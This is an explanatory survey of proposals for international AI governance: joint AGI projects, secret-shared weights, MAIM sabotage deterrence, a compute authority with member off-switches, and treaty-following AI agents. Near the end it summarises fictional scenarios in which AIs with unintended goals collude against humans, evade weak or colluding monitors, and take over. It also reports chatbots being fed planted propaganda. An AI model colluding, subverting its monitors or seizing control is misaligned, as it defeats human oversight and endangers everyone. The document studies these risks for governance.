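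The proposal's summary includes two safeguards against seizure that are missing from the draft treaty. One is kill switches that would let the leaders of all the founding countries disable the data centres. (How many leaders should have to agree is a separate problem.) If a switch worked by sending a signal, American soldiers could disconnect the data centre before the signal arrived. Chips that stopped unless they regularly received new permission would be harder to defeat. If each permission lasted a day, the data centre would stop within a day of being seized.

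That would still be too slow to prevent theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of 100 gigabits per second can copy that in under three minutes. The United States could then run the copy on the many chips its cloud companies would still have outside the project. To prevent this, the allies would have to detect the seizure and agree to act within minutes, knowing that a false alarm would shut down a project they had spent billions on.

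The author doubts that Washington would accept the switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would reduce the computing power the United States could seize but leave the American chips running.

The other safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine agreed. One way to do this is *secret sharing*, which splits the key that unlocks the weights. In a simple two-person version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one other point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. A more complicated curve lets any six of the nine founders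 recover the key, while fewer than six learn nothing about it.

Secret sharing would protect a stored model well, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run it. Once six founders had unlocked the model for an American data centre, the United States would have the weights in chips on its own territory. Confidential computing might not keep the weights hidden, given Scher and Thiergart's doubts about the security of existing chips.

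The founders could instead run the finished model only outside the United States. American engineers would still know how to train another one. If the original run took three months on all the project's chips, a repeat would take about six on the American half, which would at least give the allies time to respond. But the American data centres could no longer run the project's best models, so the plan would appeal less to Washington. It also wouldn't solve the problem of training, since the weights have to be on the chips while a model is learning.

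Like the Baruch Plan, the proposal spreads facilities across countries to discourage seizure, but the United States would have as much computing power as the other eight founders combined. The allies could also stop supplying chipmaking equipment, which would hurt the United States more than any pressure they could apply in the 1960s, when it needed no foreign technology to build satellites. But Forethought notes that this dependence could end once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. The allies would therefore have the least influence when they needed it, after the project succeeded. The 2025 paper leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

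### What happened to Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone. President Kennedy's government chose to share one because it wanted a victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated for the best terms they could get.

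Negotiators reached the interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. Comsat also managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Intelsat shows that allies can build an important technology together quickly, even when one of them has most of the votes.

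Intelsat's payment rules were also much stricter than the IAEA's. A member that paid late owed 6% annual interest and lost its rights after three months, compared with two years at the IAEA. After another three months, the governing committee could treat it as having withdrawn. Intelsat's members had another reason to pay, since they were buying part of a business that would return money to them.

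The initial terms were meant to keep the American share above half. As new countries joined, existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, so the United States would keep at least 50.6% (61% × 0.83). In return, it had to promise to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat itself. By 1996 Comsat's share was 19%, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

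The AGI treaty would also be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The Europeans could expect better terms from Intelsat later because they were catching up in technology, but if AGI made the United States more dominant, it would have less reason to give up votes, as Forethought acknowledges. The allies might be safer if the first treaty set out the later reductions in American votes, although the United States could still refuse to honour them.

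Intelsat's monopoly lasted only while the United States supported it. In 1965 the American government banned launches of rival communications satellites from the United States, and no other Western country then had its own launcher. President Ronald Reagan allowed competition in 1984. Private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables then took business from Intelsat, whose managers thought that so many governments took too long to make decisions.

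GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) describes how the organisation ended. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company. In 2000 Congress made Intelsat's licences to serve the American market conditional on how it privatised. In July 2001 Intelsat, which by then had 148 member countries, transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda. Comsat was still the largest shareholder, with 21.8%, but the United States influenced the outcome more through its laws than through its votes.

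Intelsat's gradual loss of its monopoly mainly meant cheaper telephone calls. A similar decline would be far more dangerous for a joint AGI project, because a second developer could restart the race that the monopoly was supposed to prevent. Intelsat's members were also never tempted to seize it, because controlling a telephone network would not have let one of them overpower the others.

### Reasons to join, and the author's doubts

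The proposal's case for American membership is that allies would share the cost, provide researchers and guarantee chip supplies. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China or start a rival project. According to the proposal, many of these threats seem unlikely now, but governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless. This is plausible, but there would then be little time to agree on voting rules or build secure switches. The proposal therefore calls for working out the details in advance.

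The author only tentatively supports such a project and does not currently plan to develop the idea further. The main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. A slow project could also fall behind an outside competitor.

The author has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. One reason is that AI systems may speed up AI research less than expected. Another is that customer demand alone may lead companies to learn how to make AI do what people intend. If both are true, there is less need for a monopoly that can stop and start development, but giving one organisation so much power is still dangerous.

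### Building without the United States

The opposite approach is for middle-sized countries to build advanced AI themselves. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI skills and resources but too little money or computing power to keep up alone. The 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several members of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. (Adrien Abecassis, of the Paris Peace Forum, is not the Abecassis who helped write MIRI's draft agreement.)

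They argue that these countries must otherwise choose between dependency and weakness. If the countries rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Freely available models only partly solve this problem, because governments may stop companies from releasing the most capable ones.

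The partnership would pool chips, data and researchers. It would have a few central facilities, and its managers could act without every government's agreement. The blueprint leaves the voting rules and the division of costs to the founders. No single country would start with most of the votes or half of the data centres, so a seizure by one host would probably be less dangerous than under the Forethought plan.

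The shortage of computing power is severe. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100s in known clusters, nearly 14 times as many as the other G7 countries combined. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues think better methods could partly close the gap. They also hope to attract researchers home, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure probably overstates the available talent because it includes people who have moved to American companies and may not want to leave.

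The two proposals also assume very different costs. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that such estimates are unreliable. At their growth rate of 2.4 times a year, it would cost about $38 billion in 2030. Forethought expects $1 trillion by about the same time. Middle powers could perhaps afford the lower figure together, but they probably couldn't afford the higher one without the United States.

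The members would also depend on American chips, so the US government could stop the partnership by refusing to sell them. The partnership would add another frontier developer without limiting the existing ones, so it would not be a non-proliferation body and could make racing worse. Its members nevertheless hope to encourage safer practices and gain influence over international rules.

The blueprint might be more useful as preparation for joint ownership. The Forethought author wants a small group of democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, so that they can demand a real check on American power. A partnership that already had chips, researchers and a working model could make the founders' consent rule a condition of joining. It could also resume its own work if the United States seized the joint project, provided its members had kept their own laboratories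 when they joined.

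## A compute authority whose members each hold an off-switch

The Forethought plan's best protection against an American takeover was kill switches that the United States would probably refuse. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, which an individual published on an online forum in 2026, is built around such switches. Under it, one international organisation would control most of the world's advanced computing, and its members could shut that computing down, normally by vote and as a last resort by force.

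The strategy combines two earlier ideas: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage, and the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be a single laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise never to use such weapons, so they would try to wreck the project first. They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally fire missiles at data centres and power stations. If every government expects this response, none should gain by racing to build superintelligence.

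The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to AGI lacks this restraint. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a chance π of succeeding and bringing a gain V, and otherwise provokes retaliation that costs D. Leaving aside fixed costs, a first strike pays only if:

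πV > (1 − π)D

If π is 0.1, a first strike is attractive only when V is more than nine times D, so a more destructive war makes a strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, a state that waits does not make a global disaster less likely, because its rival may cause one anyway. The cost of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the state's decision. MAIM is meant to make waiting safer, since a state that can wreck its rival's project has less need to finish first.

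The main trigger for sabotage would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that governments should discuss their red lines, escalate in steps and avoid protecting data centres so heavily that rivals panic. They hope threats will eventually lead to inspections, because governments will not open their projects to each other without a strong reason.

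### Critics of MAIM and the replies

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM has none of them to the same degree. For example, everyone can recognise a missile launch, but AI companies automate their research gradually. A rival would have to decide which small step justified an attack, and might not see that step if the work took place in a hidden data centre.

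Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point, but everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could hand its research over to AI without any visible change to the building.

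MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular argument. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI also fears that a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that spying can provide the first evidence. Their answer helps more when a project is large and poorly secured, as they think projects are today, than when a government has decided to hide it.

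Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI developers can restore a saved copy of their model or move the work elsewhere. In simulation exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but did not stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay would still be useful, partly because protecting a project takes money and effort, but slowing a race is a much more modest aim than deterring it.

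A government might also be too afraid of retaliation to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, not in response to an attack. This distinguishes MAIM from nuclear deterrence, but a government considering sabotage would still have to fear its rival's nuclear weapons.

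*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race, which would tempt rivals to attack with or without MAIM. They are probably right that some temptation would exist anyway, but a declared policy of sabotage would lead both militaries to prepare for it and expect it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

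Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and protect and disperse their data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over limiting its progress. If progress is not gradual and one country pulls far ahead in a few months, resilience may come too late for the others.

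MIRI would keep deterrence but move the red line to something easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. The Multi-Sovereign strategy takes a similar approach by putting most chips in a few known places.

### One laboratory for everyone

The idea of a monopoly comes partly from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023). The proposed consortium would be the only organisation allowed to train a model with more than about 10^24 operations, the same limit MIRI later used in its draft agreement. Members would restrict chip exports to countries that refused to cooperate and order cloud companies to block larger training runs.

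The consortium's researchers would first try to match the capabilities of existing models using designs that people could understand and control, and would build stronger models only if this worked. They would work in a closely guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in a country such as Singapore that has good relations with both the United States and China. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. *Taking control* (2023) similarly combines the consortium with a worldwide limit on computing, so that its researchers would not have to hurry.

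Hausenloy and colleagues accept that one laboratory might be less inventive than many, and that admitting researchers from every country would make secrets harder to protect. They set aside whether governments would agree to a ban on outside training, and they give members no independent way to stop the consortium if its managers became reckless or one state took control. The Multi-Sovereign strategy is meant to fill this gap by adding MAIM's threat of disruption to the consortium's monopoly.

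### What the organisation would control

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most advanced chips at one or a few monitored sites. It could start with existing data centres and merge them over time. It would track new chips from the factory to these sites and would be the only body allowed to supervise AI research above a compute threshold. The threshold would fall as algorithms improved.

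The organisation would also control the computing used to run finished models, which most other proposals largely do not control. Members would use its models for approved purposes, and it would monitor every exchange between those models and the outside world. Quotas would divide access partly by population and need, so India might eventually get far more computing than it has today. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

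Members and the organisation would have five ways to respond to a violation.

| Response | Who can use it | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the most advanced models | The organisation, with the support of a small share of members | Minor violations |
| Cut access to all advanced models | The organisation, with the support of a larger share | More serious violations |
| Reduce access to computing in general | The organisation, with broad support | The gravest violations |
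| Switch off chips remotely | About 30% of members, without the organisation's consent | Dangerous projects, including the organisation's own |
| Attack a data centre | Any state with the weapons to do it | Extreme cases |

The first three responses suit a member that depends on the organisation's computers, but they would do little against a host country that had seized the chips on its territory. Members would then need the off-switch or, if that failed, missiles. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths from a missile strike.

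The voting rules leave a loophole because cutting a member's computing through the organisation requires broad support, but a much smaller group can switch the chips off. If the switch can target particular sites or users, a coalition that loses a vote on penalties could use it to impose a harsher penalty. The treaty would need to define which dangers justify a shutdown and let the other members turn the chips back on.

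The proposal doesn't specify how the switch would work. The chips could, for example, run only while they keep receiving permission from at least 15 of 20 members. If six members refused, the chips would stop, even if the host country had cut off outside signals. But the chips would also stop if six members lost their connections.

### Six votes out of twenty

One proposal would let around 30% of members trigger the off-switch, or six members out of 20, though the threshold could be higher, even above 50%. The threshold is meant to be low enough that a large coalition cannot protect a dangerous project, and high enough that a handful of states cannot abuse the off-switch.

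Suppose that each member independently has a 10% chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown that is not justified. The chance that exactly k members want it is:

C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from 20. The probabilities for k = 6 and above add up to about 1%, so wrongful shutdowns would be rare.

But governments often act together. If five allies want a wrongful shutdown, they need only one of the other 15 members to join them. If each of those members has an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%.

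If the danger is real, a low threshold helps greatly. If each member independently has a 50% chance of recognising the danger, at least six will recognise it about 98% of the time, but at least eleven, a majority, will do so only about 41% of the time. The table also shows a threshold of eight.

| Votes needed | Wrongful shutdown, members independent | Wrongful shutdown, five allies want it | Shutdown when the danger is real |
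|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 79% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 18% | 87% |
| 11 | Below 0.001% | 0.2% | 41% |

Raising the threshold from six to eight would therefore remove most of the danger posed by a group of five, while still stopping most dangerous projects. But the right number depends on who joins. The author hopes European countries will found the organisation. If six of them belonged to a 20-member body and voted together, they could switch off everyone's chips without persuading anyone else.

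Alliances can also protect a violator. Suppose ten members always side with the country running a dangerous project, and the other ten each have a 50% chance of recognising the danger. Six votes for a shutdown would then be available only about 38% of the time. This is still better than majority rule, under which the ten allies could always block a shutdown.

The 98% figure also assumes that members reach their judgements separately. If they all rely on the same inspectors' report, which has a 50% chance of convincing everyone and otherwise convinces no one, the chance of a shutdown is 50% whatever the threshold. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why such reports may be inconclusive. Nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Researchers have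 no comparable measurement that shows an AI system will cause harm before it does so.

A two-stage rule would work better than a single threshold. Six members could stop a site for a week, and eleven would have to agree to keep it off. If inspectors used the week to collect evidence, and each member's chance of recognising a real danger rose to 80%, eleven would agree more than 99% of the time. Five allies could still cause a wrongful shutdown, but they could rarely extend it. Even a week without computing could do serious damage if hospitals and banks depended on the organisation's models.

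### The Coal and Steel Community as a model

The organisation would need to build its sites and move chips quickly, so the author would give it a strong executive modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the Community after the Second World War to put the industries that supplied their armies under common control. Its executive, the High Authority, could make binding decisions and fine companies. A Council of national ministers had to approve some important decisions, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss the High Authority by a two-thirds vote.

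The compute organisation would have similar checks. Governments would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliamentary body could remove them. A large enough minority of members could also order a pause in AI development, even if the executive objected. This power goes further than the Community's rules, which generally required the Council to act by a majority or unanimously.

The Community was set up encouragingly quickly. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, announced the idea in May 1950, governments signed the treaty eleven months later, and the institutions were at work by August 1952. The author thinks governments could move even faster if they feared for their survival. But 27 months would still be a long time in AI. The author estimates that better methods may increase what a fixed set of chips can do about tenfold a year, or almost 180-fold over that time.

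The summary of the Multi-Sovereign strategy omits who would fund the organisation. The Community's High Authority raised its own money through a levy on coal and steel production, normally capped at 1%, which companies paid directly. A similar levy on computing could keep the organisation running when a government paid its dues late or withheld them, though a host government could order companies not to pay.

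The political comparison is weaker. West Germany was still under Allied occupation in 1950 and did not fully control its heavy industry, so joining the European Coal and Steel Community brought it closer to equality with its neighbours. The United States would be giving up a lead by joining a compute organisation. Britain, then western Europe's largest coal producer, refused to put its mines under the High Authority, and the six founding members went ahead without it. But a compute organisation without the United States would have few of the world's advanced chips to control.

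Even once the Community was running, the High Authority did not always get its way. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked the Council for emergency powers to limit production and imports. The Council refused because several governments preferred to handle the crisis themselves. Governments would have even more reason to take back control in an AI crisis, because the organisation would hold something much more valuable than coal.

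### Would members have a reason to cheat?

The author claims that members would have "no rational incentive to defect" because they would share better AI than they could build alone, other members would probably catch a cheat, and a hidden project would have far fewer chips than the organisation. Putting most chips in known places would also raise the chance of detection in the earlier breakout condition, as the Baruch Plan tried to do for uranium enrichment.

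This argument is good while the organisation keeps improving its models, but weaker during a pause. If a member hid chips equal to 1% of the organisation's, and better methods made them ten times more effective each year, after two years the hidden chips could do as much as the organisation's whole stock could when the pause began. The author criticises other proposals for letting secret projects catch up during a pause, but this organisation would sometimes pause too.

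Hiding that many chips would be difficult, but the paper does not rule it out, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while running a secret weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence underestimated the programme's size about tenfold until defectors revealed it. Chips made before the agreement would be especially hard to account for.

A government with no wish to dominate anyone might also hide chips if its hospitals, banks and army relied on the organisation's computers, because it would worry about a wrongful shutdown. Suppose the five allies from the earlier example always vote together and have a 10% chance each year of wanting such a shutdown. With a threshold of six, one would happen in about 8% of years, with a 57% chance of at least one in a decade. A secret reserve of chips would be a sensible precaution, but other members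 who found it could not easily tell whether its owner was preparing for an emergency or for breakout.

They could reduce this temptation by allowing each country a declared reserve that inspectors monitored and that could run only older models. This would weaken the off-switch slightly but give honest governments much less reason to cheat.

Only a few members could destroy a well-defended data centre in the United States or China, so the final check of attacking one would mostly belong to the great powers. If one of them suspected that the organisation was about to fall under a rival's control and could not find five other votes, it might strike before the rival gained a decisive advantage. The rival, expecting this, might seize the nearest site first or move chips somewhere safer. A lower voting threshold would reduce the need for such an attack but make wrongful shutdowns more common.

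The author prefers sites that missiles can reach, because an organisation that nobody could stop might become a tyranny. Dispersing and protecting data centres, as Mazarr advises, would make a surprise attack less tempting but the organisation harder to stop. The choice depends on whether members have more to fear from each other's missiles or from whoever controls the organisation.

### Pressing states to join

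The author doubts that the United States and China will join early, and wants France, Britain and the European Union to pressure them. European countries would build a coalition, make French and British nuclear forces harder to destroy, and announce that some AI projects could provoke a response. The response might begin with trade restrictions, then escalate to cyberattacks and other sabotage, and finally to missile strikes on data centres.

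The author calls this a warning rather than a threat, because the Europeans would be defending themselves and offering cooperation that benefits everyone. An American president probably wouldn't see the difference. The author also thinks missile strikes need not start a nuclear war, and points out that Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking one. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war Russia had started, whereas France would be attacking an ally over a project Washington might consider vital to its safety.

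Vague triggers would add to the danger. One suggested trigger is a country revealing too little about how it uses its computing. This partly avoids the circular problem that MIRI found in MAIM, since an outsider can see that a country is refusing inspections without knowing what it is building. But it would expose a country to attack for protecting ordinary military secrets.

Coercion could undermine the organisation even if it got countries to join. A country that joined to avoid missile strikes would value its membership less than one that joined freely, and would have good reason to hide chips until it was strong enough to leave. The author is unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm, and is least confident about trying to change public opinion in other countries, which could provoke a backlash.

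Europeans could try the voluntary parts first by designing the organisation, testing a shared off-switch on their own data centres and inviting others to join. If broad cooperation fails, the author's second choice is a joint AI project, led by the United States and its democratic allies, that would pause when AI began to automate much of AI research. The allies would then need a way to make sure the United States paused.

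## AI systems as the treaty's enforcers

Several proposals would build a treaty's rules into AI systems, so that a government's compliance with a promise to pause would no longer depend entirely on officials who might change their minds. The proposals differ in how much people would still decide.

| Design | What the AI does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's assistant | Picks out images or records worth checking | Whether anyone has cheated |
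| Sealed inspector | Examines secret material and reports only a verdict | What to ask, and how to respond |
| Treaty-following agents | Refuse a government's orders that would breach a treaty | What the treaty says, and disputes about its meaning |
| Jointly built enforcer | Finds violations and stops them | Possibly nothing, once it is running |

### Helping inspectors look

The IAEA already uses software to help inspectors review pictures from its surveillance cameras, which photograph fuel stores and other sensitive areas at regular intervals. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes produces about 105,000 a year, nearly all showing nothing of interest. Older review software picks out pictures in which part of the scene has changed, but a passing worker can trigger it. The agency has therefore been developing machine-learning software that recognises particular objects, such as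 the heavy casks that carry spent fuel.

Suppose a cask appears in 20 of those 105,000 pictures. If the software spots 95% of the pictures with a cask and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, an inspector has about 124 pictures to review. The inspector still decides what they mean, and can check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many casks the software misses. An AI inspectorate could use similar software to sort alarms from thousands of chips. This is the least risky way to use AI in a treaty, but it doesn't help with a government that refuses to let foreigners see its records.

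### Letting a machine see the secrets

A sealed AI inspector might help with such a government. Two governments would agree on an AI model and a list of questions, then install the model on a sealed computer in the country being inspected. The inspected country would give code and training records to the model. The computer would report only whether the country had complied, then erase everything else.

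British and Norwegian scientists jointly developed a simpler device to check whether a container held weapons plutonium. It showed a green or red light and kept the measurements hidden. An AI could answer less precise questions, such as whether a program's real purpose was to train a banned model, but no arms control treaty yet relies on one for this.

Even yes-or-no answers reveal information, and twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). The treaty would therefore have to set the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

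Each side would also worry that the other had tampered with the machine. For hardware, the host can make ten copies and let visiting inspectors take some apart. If the host had tampered with two of the ten and the inspectors dismantled five at random, they would have a 78% chance of opening at least one bad copy. This does not work for the AI model itself, because every copy contains the same numbers and nobody can tell from those numbers everything the model might do.

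Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, considers a similar arbitrator for agreements between AI systems. It would judge whether each party meant to keep its promises but would not punish anyone. If several parties of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. But the arbitrator might have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and running it could cost more than the agreements were worth. Leskelä points out that even a large advantage in capability might not be enough, since people still cannot fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons.

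An arbitrator between states could check records against a declaration more easily than it could judge whether a government's own AI systems would keep to a treaty in future. The second task is closer to the problem Leskelä describes.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper published by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes designing governments' AI agents to follow a designated treaty. These agents might plan military supplies, run computer networks or carry out AI research. They would normally do what officials told them, but would refuse any action that breached the treaty. If the treaty banned attacks on power grids, for example, an agent would refuse to help plan one, whoever gave the order.

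In the simplest version, an agent would reason in writing before it acted:

1. It checks whether the goal, or any step towards it, might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant article and considers the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other rules of international law or a tribunal's rulings.
4. It estimates the chance of a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk the treaty allows.
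5. It goes ahead, or refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

If the treaty allowed a 5% risk of a breach and the agent put the risk from an action at 20%, it would refuse to take the action. A full legal analysis of every action would be slow and expensive, so agents might do one only in doubtful cases, or reuse the reasoning from similar cases.

Governments could also write much longer treaties, because an AI agent can consult thousands of pages while it works. A treaty could set rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, and others that would take effect only if someone invented a particular technology. But diplomats would still have to agree on all those pages, and the rules in a longer text could conflict in more places.

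#### Who interprets the text

Each agent would interpret the treaty for itself to decide what it may do, but its reading would not bind other states. By default it would follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in good faith, in their ordinary meaning and context, and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider later agreements between the members and how members have applied the treaty. If the meaning is still unclear, they can look at records of the negotiations. The convention does not require interpreters to be human.

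These rules leave room for honest disagreement. Government lawyers usually look for a defensible reading that suits their government, and governments would probably want their AI agents to do the same. American and Chinese agents could then follow the same treaty and behave differently.

A government could also try to influence the agents by publishing false accounts of how states had applied the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. Agents that consulted only an authenticated record would be harder to mislead.

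As an alternative, the paper suggests that members write special rules of interpretation and appoint a human tribunal to settle disputes. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, so that agents have precedents before a crisis. This approach seems better suited to an AI treaty, since terms such as "self-replication" have no settled meaning in international law. But the tribunal would have great power, and its judges could drift away from what the members intended.

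#### How a state shows that its agents are bound

A government cannot prove that its AI agents follow a treaty just by saying so. Other members would want evidence that each agent ran an approved model, that nobody had changed the model, and that the government was not using other agents for forbidden work.

Inspectors could compare a model's weights with an approved copy and measure its energy use to check whether it was doing more computation than its written reasoning suggested. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal decisions with an independent agent's. As with random checks on chips, a small sample would probably include at least one of several hundred forbidden actions, provided the agents reported those actions.

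*Treaty-Following AI* leaves this problem open. The design is meant to spare governments intrusive inspections, but a defence ministry would have to prove what was running on its most secret computers. It might still prefer proving one fact about its software to letting inspectors follow everything the software did. The sealed inspector and hardware guarantees described earlier might help provide that proof, which means treaty-following agents depend on other unfinished technology.

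#### Who is responsible for a breach

If an AI agent broke the treaty, its government might claim that the machine had acted alone. The usual rules on state responsibility are articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They hold a state responsible for its official bodies, even when those bodies exceed their instructions, and for others who act under its direction or control. But the commission's commentary says that an act of the state must involve "some action or omission by a human ...", so some lawyers doubt that the articles cover AI agents.

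The paper considers four solutions. A new treaty on liability for AI would take too long. Giving agents legal personality under international law would separate them from their governments, which might help governments avoid blame. Giving them legal personality under national law could work but is unnecessary. The paper's preferred solution is to treat an agent's conduct as the state's own, because the state instructs the agent, supplies its computing power and can turn it off. Members could remove any doubt by writing this rule into the treaty.

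They would also have a technical reason to do so, because an agent that was good at law might argue that the treaty bound only states and left the agent free to act.

Companies' AI agents need separate rules because companies cannot sign treaties. Each member state could pass a law requiring these agents to follow the treaty, or accept responsibility for every agent operating from its territory. Otherwise a government could give the forbidden work to a friendly company.

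### One enforcer for both sides

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a more ambitious design. If researchers could make a superintelligence follow a written specification, they could also make it follow a treaty. The United States and China would design such a system together, and it would gradually replace each country's existing AI.

In the scenario's example, a country breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. If the two countries have equal computing power, a rough measure of strength, the cheating country still controls 70% of its own systems but faces the other 30% plus all of its rival's, or 130% in total. If it started with twice its rival's computing power, it controls 140% of the rival's total and faces 160%. Such a country would have more computing power than its opponents until a quarter of its systems had been replaced, so the weaker side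 would probably want the stronger one to replace its first quarter before the weaker side began.

The jointly built AI, Consensus-1, appears in the scenario's race ending, in which the United States decides not to slow down. By then the leading American and Chinese AIs both have goals their makers never intended, and they have secretly agreed to help each other against humans. In 2029 the two governments reach what looks like a peace agreement. Consensus-1 inherits the two AIs' distorted goals, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons that kill nearly everyone.

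The treaty fails because the governments let AI systems they could not understand design its enforcer. Earlier in the story, the American company uses three older models to monitor its newest one. Two are too weak to notice much, and the third is colluding with the newest model, which designed much of the monitoring system.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with a less terrible ending. Three AIs, one of them loyal to the United States, design Consensus-1, which enforces both a public arms control treaty and a private bargain that gives the two disloyal AIs three-quarters of outer space. Only senior American officials know about the bargain. The other governments sign the treaty without learning that Consensus-1 will also enforce a second agreement.

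In this version, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. Until those chips are ready, governments shut down about 90% of AI computing and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. They hope to keep hidden computing below 5% of the original total, but that could still be half as much as the 10% running legally, and the hidden chips would still have their fast cables.

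Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. Both stories are fiction, so they are weak evidence of how likely any of this is and are more useful for finding weaknesses in the design.

### What delegation could add

Software can monitor a site continuously, while inspections leave gaps. If inspectors visited once every 30 days, a forbidden training run that took 12 days would have a 60% chance of falling between visits.

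Machines could also reduce how much a government has to reveal. In the earlier breakout example, exposing secrets raised the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 57% to 77%. A sealed inspector could bring the required rate back towards 57%.

The third benefit is that a country's commitment might survive an election, unlike the American commitment to the Iran nuclear deal. If a new leader wanted to break an AI treaty, the government's own AI agents would refuse to help. Such agents could also make promises to share the benefits of AI more believable, because they would keep making the agreed transfers after the richer country no longer needed its partners.

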